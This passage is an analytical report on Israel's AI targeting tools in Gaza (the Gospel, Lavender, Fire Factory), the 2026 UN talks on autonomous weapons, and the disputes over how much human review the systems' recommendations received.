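There is still no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A UN-backed expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument and adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, met in Geneva and agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

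The convention decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that two EU diplomats named Israel among the other states that resisted binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had sought a binding instrument for autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026), regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

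Even a binding treaty might not have covered Fire Factory. The expert group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Fire Factory's plans need human approval, so it seems to fall outside that description. It would come closer if the IDF connected it to target-finding software and armed drones and removed the approval step. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a separate UN forum that now discusses military uses of AI more broadly. Decision-support systems fit more naturally there.

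## How later reporting on the Gospel and Lavender changed the picture

Hamas-led groups attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, less than three months after the Bloomberg report. The IDF responded with a far larger bombing campaign in Gaza than any before it. Within weeks, Israeli intelligence officers were anonymously telling journalists how the military's target-finding software worked in practice, though they discussed the Gospel and Lavender rather than Fire Factory.

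### The Gospel

In late November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Senior Hamas officials usually went into tunnels when a war began, so many of these homes belonged to fairly junior members. One former officer said the system put quantity before quality. Another source, who had worked in Kochavi's targeting directorate, said staff worked from a checklist and felt the army judged them by how many targets they generated.

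The article's best-known figure came from the IDF, which said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Dividing each campaign's total by its length gives the daily pace.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
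| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The 15,000 figure covers every target the IDF attacked, not just those the Gospel proposed. In the first five days, about half the targets were what the IDF called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Sources said the army bombed these mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

In 2014 and 2021, according to the same sources, 100 to 200 strikes a day used up every target of military value within three weeks or less. In 2023 the IDF kept up more than twice that rate for five weeks. One explanation for the sustained pace is the Gospel, and another is that the IDF became willing to strike more kinds of target. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing then. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so one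 home for each would provide enough targets for ten weeks at the 2023 pace. The two explanations reinforce each other, since the IDF would have struggled to act on the wider criteria without software that found homes quickly.

### Lavender

Lavender marks people rather than buildings. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate assassination targets. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men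 so the air force could bomb them after they entered their family homes.

The Washington Post described Lavender's scoring in a December 2024 investigation that the NZ Herald republished. Lavender gives each person a percentage for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, and so does often changing phone numbers and addresses. People fleeing a war also change phones and addresses, so those changes probably became a less reliable sign of militancy once the bombing started.

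At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. These figures are only illustrative, because 20 seconds was one officer's habit and the IDF did not attack everyone on the list. But checking only that a target was male would not prevent an attack on a man with no link to Hamas.

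The number of bystanders the IDF was willing to kill probably mattered more than the error rate. According to Fortune (2024), the sources said officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Washington Post article in the NZ Herald cites similar figures of about 15 from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, and 20 from The New York Times. Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. In 100 strikes, a 10% error rate would mean 10 wrong targets, while a limit of 15 would allow up to 1,500 civilian deaths even if every target were correct.

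Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the IDF as denying that binding directives ever gave "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. A source for +972 Magazine had described something similar, saying that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. The source may have meant the most deaths officers could approve without asking a superior, with a separate judgment still required for each strike. Practice may also have departed from the written directives.

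### The replies

The IDF (2024) published its main response in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF says the Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence on militants, not a list of people eligible for attack. It says neither system may be the sole basis for a target. Under the process it describes, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm.

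The IDF's 2024 statement describes the rules but gives no figures for how long analysts took or how often they rejected a suggestion, so it doesn't refute officers who said that people skipped steps. Its claim that the tools cannot generate targets on their own also seems to conflict with the IDF's earlier publicity. In November 2023, the military said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and Kochavi had boasted earlier that year that "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". Both accounts can be true if the earlier "targets" were only suggestions, but then Kochavi's figure is much weaker evidence of how many targets the IDF could properly check.

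Mimran and Dahan argue that the 20-second check came very early in the process. An intelligence officer's proposal then goes to a "target room", where lawyers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers check the facts and the law, and sometimes reject it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that Abraham's own investigation partly supports this. One of his sources said that after the human check, a bombing was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

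So a strike probably received more than 20 seconds of scrutiny in total. But reviewing collateral damage means estimating how many other people will die, which would not reveal that the intended target had been misidentified as a militant. Only rechecking the intelligence could do that, and Mimran and Dahan give no figures for how often the target room rechecked it during the first weeks of the war.

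### Disputes inside the IDF

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. It found that senior officers had argued for years before the war about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether people were scrutinizing it enough. Its findings, as printed in the NZ Herald, bear directly on the assurances officials gave in July 2023.

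Officials had told Bloomberg that people vetted and approved every target. An intelligence official told the Washington Post the same thing, and the newspaper found that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, far longer than 20 seconds. But two people said that at the start of the war the IDF reduced the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. If these accounts are right, people still approved targets, but in some cases with little checking.

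The military had also said that soldiers could review how a system reached a decision. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that went to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that whoever prepared the report always knew. Colonel Uri had been willing to accept traceability without explainability, but here the IDF seems to have lost traceability as well, because of how people wrote reports rather than the complexity of a neural network.

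An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software missed slang and key phrases. Hamas members also used *batikh*, or watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

In a book written under a pen name, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021, called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg considered human approval the main safeguard. Under Sariel, the unit cut Arabic specialists, and by October 2023 engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of its employees, twice the share of a decade earlier. Two former senior commanders blamed the focus on AI for much of the surprise on October 7. The reorganization had also removed several leaders considered resistant to AI, so some of the critics may have had grievances.

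In the most detailed example, one soldier's unit had to estimate how many civilians were left in an area where the IDF planned to bomb about 50 buildings. The analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided that number by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

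Suppose 10,000 people normally live in the district and 2,400 phones connect, giving a figure of 24% and a green light. If another 1,000 people are there without a working phone, many of them children, the true figure is 34% and the light should not be green. A district average also can't show that a particular building is full. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly concluded that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If Fire Factory took its civilian numbers from a formula like this one, it could recommend the wrong hour for a strike even if its own calculations were correct.

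### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

In an early commentary, RUSI doubted that software was creating targets by itself. It considered it much more likely that machines found patterns in the data and people then created the targets. Commanders would probably want several people to cross-check each target, which would use up some of the time the AI had saved. This account is close to the IDF's own description.

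RUSI's later commentary, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, was more critical and found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Sylvia, who wrote it, argued in 2025 that the military was using AI to expand its targeting rather than refine it. Sylvia thought good data processing could in theory make targeting more accurate, but that the result depends on how much evidence the military demands before it treats someone as a target. With a score like Lavender's, lowering the cutoff from, say, 80% to 60% would add many names without any change to the software. Sylvia also thought the IDF was not trying to learn from its strikes. The IDF disputes this, and told Ynetnews in October 2026 that its assessments after strikes had prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents.

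*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, is the most direct attempt to reconcile the two accounts. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the IDF was describing what the tools were designed to do, while the anonymous officers were describing how people used them after October 7. In this reading, tools meant to help analysts became a way to validate targets quickly.

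Elliott supports this with a calculation. The IDF announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were available for targeting at any one time, which works out at roughly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target. That would be short for a complicated case, but the number of lawyers is a guess, and another IDF statement counted only 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 22 an hour. A former military lawyer also replied in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review. Elliott's distinction between design and use doesn't depend on the calculation, and it fits the Washington Post's later evidence well. The further claim that the tools became an "accelerant" for collective revenge is about motive, which the pace of strikes can't establish.

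### Did the IDF use Fire Factory in Gaza?

The target-recommendation system in the Bloomberg report resembles the Gospel and is probably the same system, but the available accounts do not name it. Bloomberg may also have been describing several programs, since the Washington Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from other algorithms.

Fire Factory is a different tool from both the Gospel and Lavender, because it plans raids.

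| | The Gospel | Lavender | Fire Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with | buildings and other objects | people | approved targets |
| Produces | suggested targets | a score for each person | a proposed raid plan |
| Evidence of use in Gaza after October 7, 2023 | IDF statements and anonymous officers | anonymous officers; the IDF confirms the database | no direct evidence |

The Washington Post named at least eight Israeli programs, including the battlefield apps Hunter and Z-Tube, but not Fire Factory. The IDF's long statement on its data tools also omits Fire Factory, though it describes planning how and when to strike as a separate job from analyzing intelligence.

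The academic mentions of Fire Factory provide no new evidence that it was used in Gaza. Mimran and Dahan list it among the tools the IDF has used, in words very close to summaries of the Bloomberg report, but name no operation. Sylvia says it was first used in combat in Gaza in 2021 but gives no source. Elliott, who relied on Mimran and Dahan for the system, at first wrote only that "if" the IDF had fed approved targets straight into it in the first weeks of the war, this would have been a serious breakdown. In a reply to the former military lawyer, Elliott dropped the "if" and wrote of the IDF speeding up strikes with Fire Factory's help, but offered no new evidence. Readers might mistake these accounts for three independent confirmations of its use in Gaza, but they probably derive from the Bloomberg report.

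The IDF probably used Fire Factory in the war. Officials confirmed in July 2023 that it was in service, and an air force attacking more than 400 targets a day clearly needs planning software. But this is an inference, and the public evidence doesn't show which strikes it planned or whether its plans increased or reduced civilian deaths.

More is publicly known about the planning software used in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* quotes Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the IDF's Matzpen software unit, who said that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now had "the same system with the same data". The IDF had formed an AI division in December 2025, and a system called LOCHEM reportedly handled planning for attacks on Iran. That role sounds similar to Fire Factory's, but the similarity doesn't show that LOCHEM is a successor or a new version.

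### The argument in 2026

The dispute returned to the news in September 2026, when Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA* won the Special Jury Prize in Venice. The title is the Israeli military's shorthand for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of Palestinian civilians calculated and intentional. The Jerusalem Post objected that calculating expected civilian deaths doesn't show intent to cause them, since commanders need the estimate to judge proportionality. It quoted Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, who explained that AI can help planners choose the direction of an attack so that the blast faces open ground instead of another building. These are good reasons to estimate civilian harm, but they don't address the complaint that the IDF accepted too much of it.

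The IDF first replied that nobody could verify who the film's witnesses were. In October it said that most of them described only the early intelligence stages, not the approval of strikes, which is much the same argument that Mimran and Dahan made in 2024. The Guardian, which released the film online on December 7, disagreed. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous testimonies. It also reports that the Guardian says some of these witnesses took part in final approval, and that the newspaper checked their accounts against leaked classified documents. If so, the IDF's argument does not apply to at least some of them. The IDF has still not said how often officers overrode AI recommendations.

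Critics and scholars have also examined the combined effect of thousands of strikes. The Open University of Israel published a volume on algorithmic war in April 2026. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay published by +972 on November 30, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that political leaders wanted more destruction than the army's normal procedures could supply, and that AI made it possible. The newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported that two days into the war, Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings.

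Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, concludes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The anecdote about the prime minister saying he doesn't care about targets supports the claim about intent better than the claim about AI. The army might have caused much of the same destruction by lowering its targeting standards, and bombing high-rises in the first days required little help from software. AI probably made more difference later, when the prewar target bank ran low. Two people told the Washington Post that the Gospel allowed the campaign to continue without a break.

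Ben Daniel's legal argument is stronger. The law of war applies to each attack separately, so a commander could judge each of 15,000 strikes proportionate and no one would have to judge the total. The argument is also relevant to Fire Factory, which plans many strikes at once and so could add up the expected civilian deaths across a whole raid and show the total to the person approving it.
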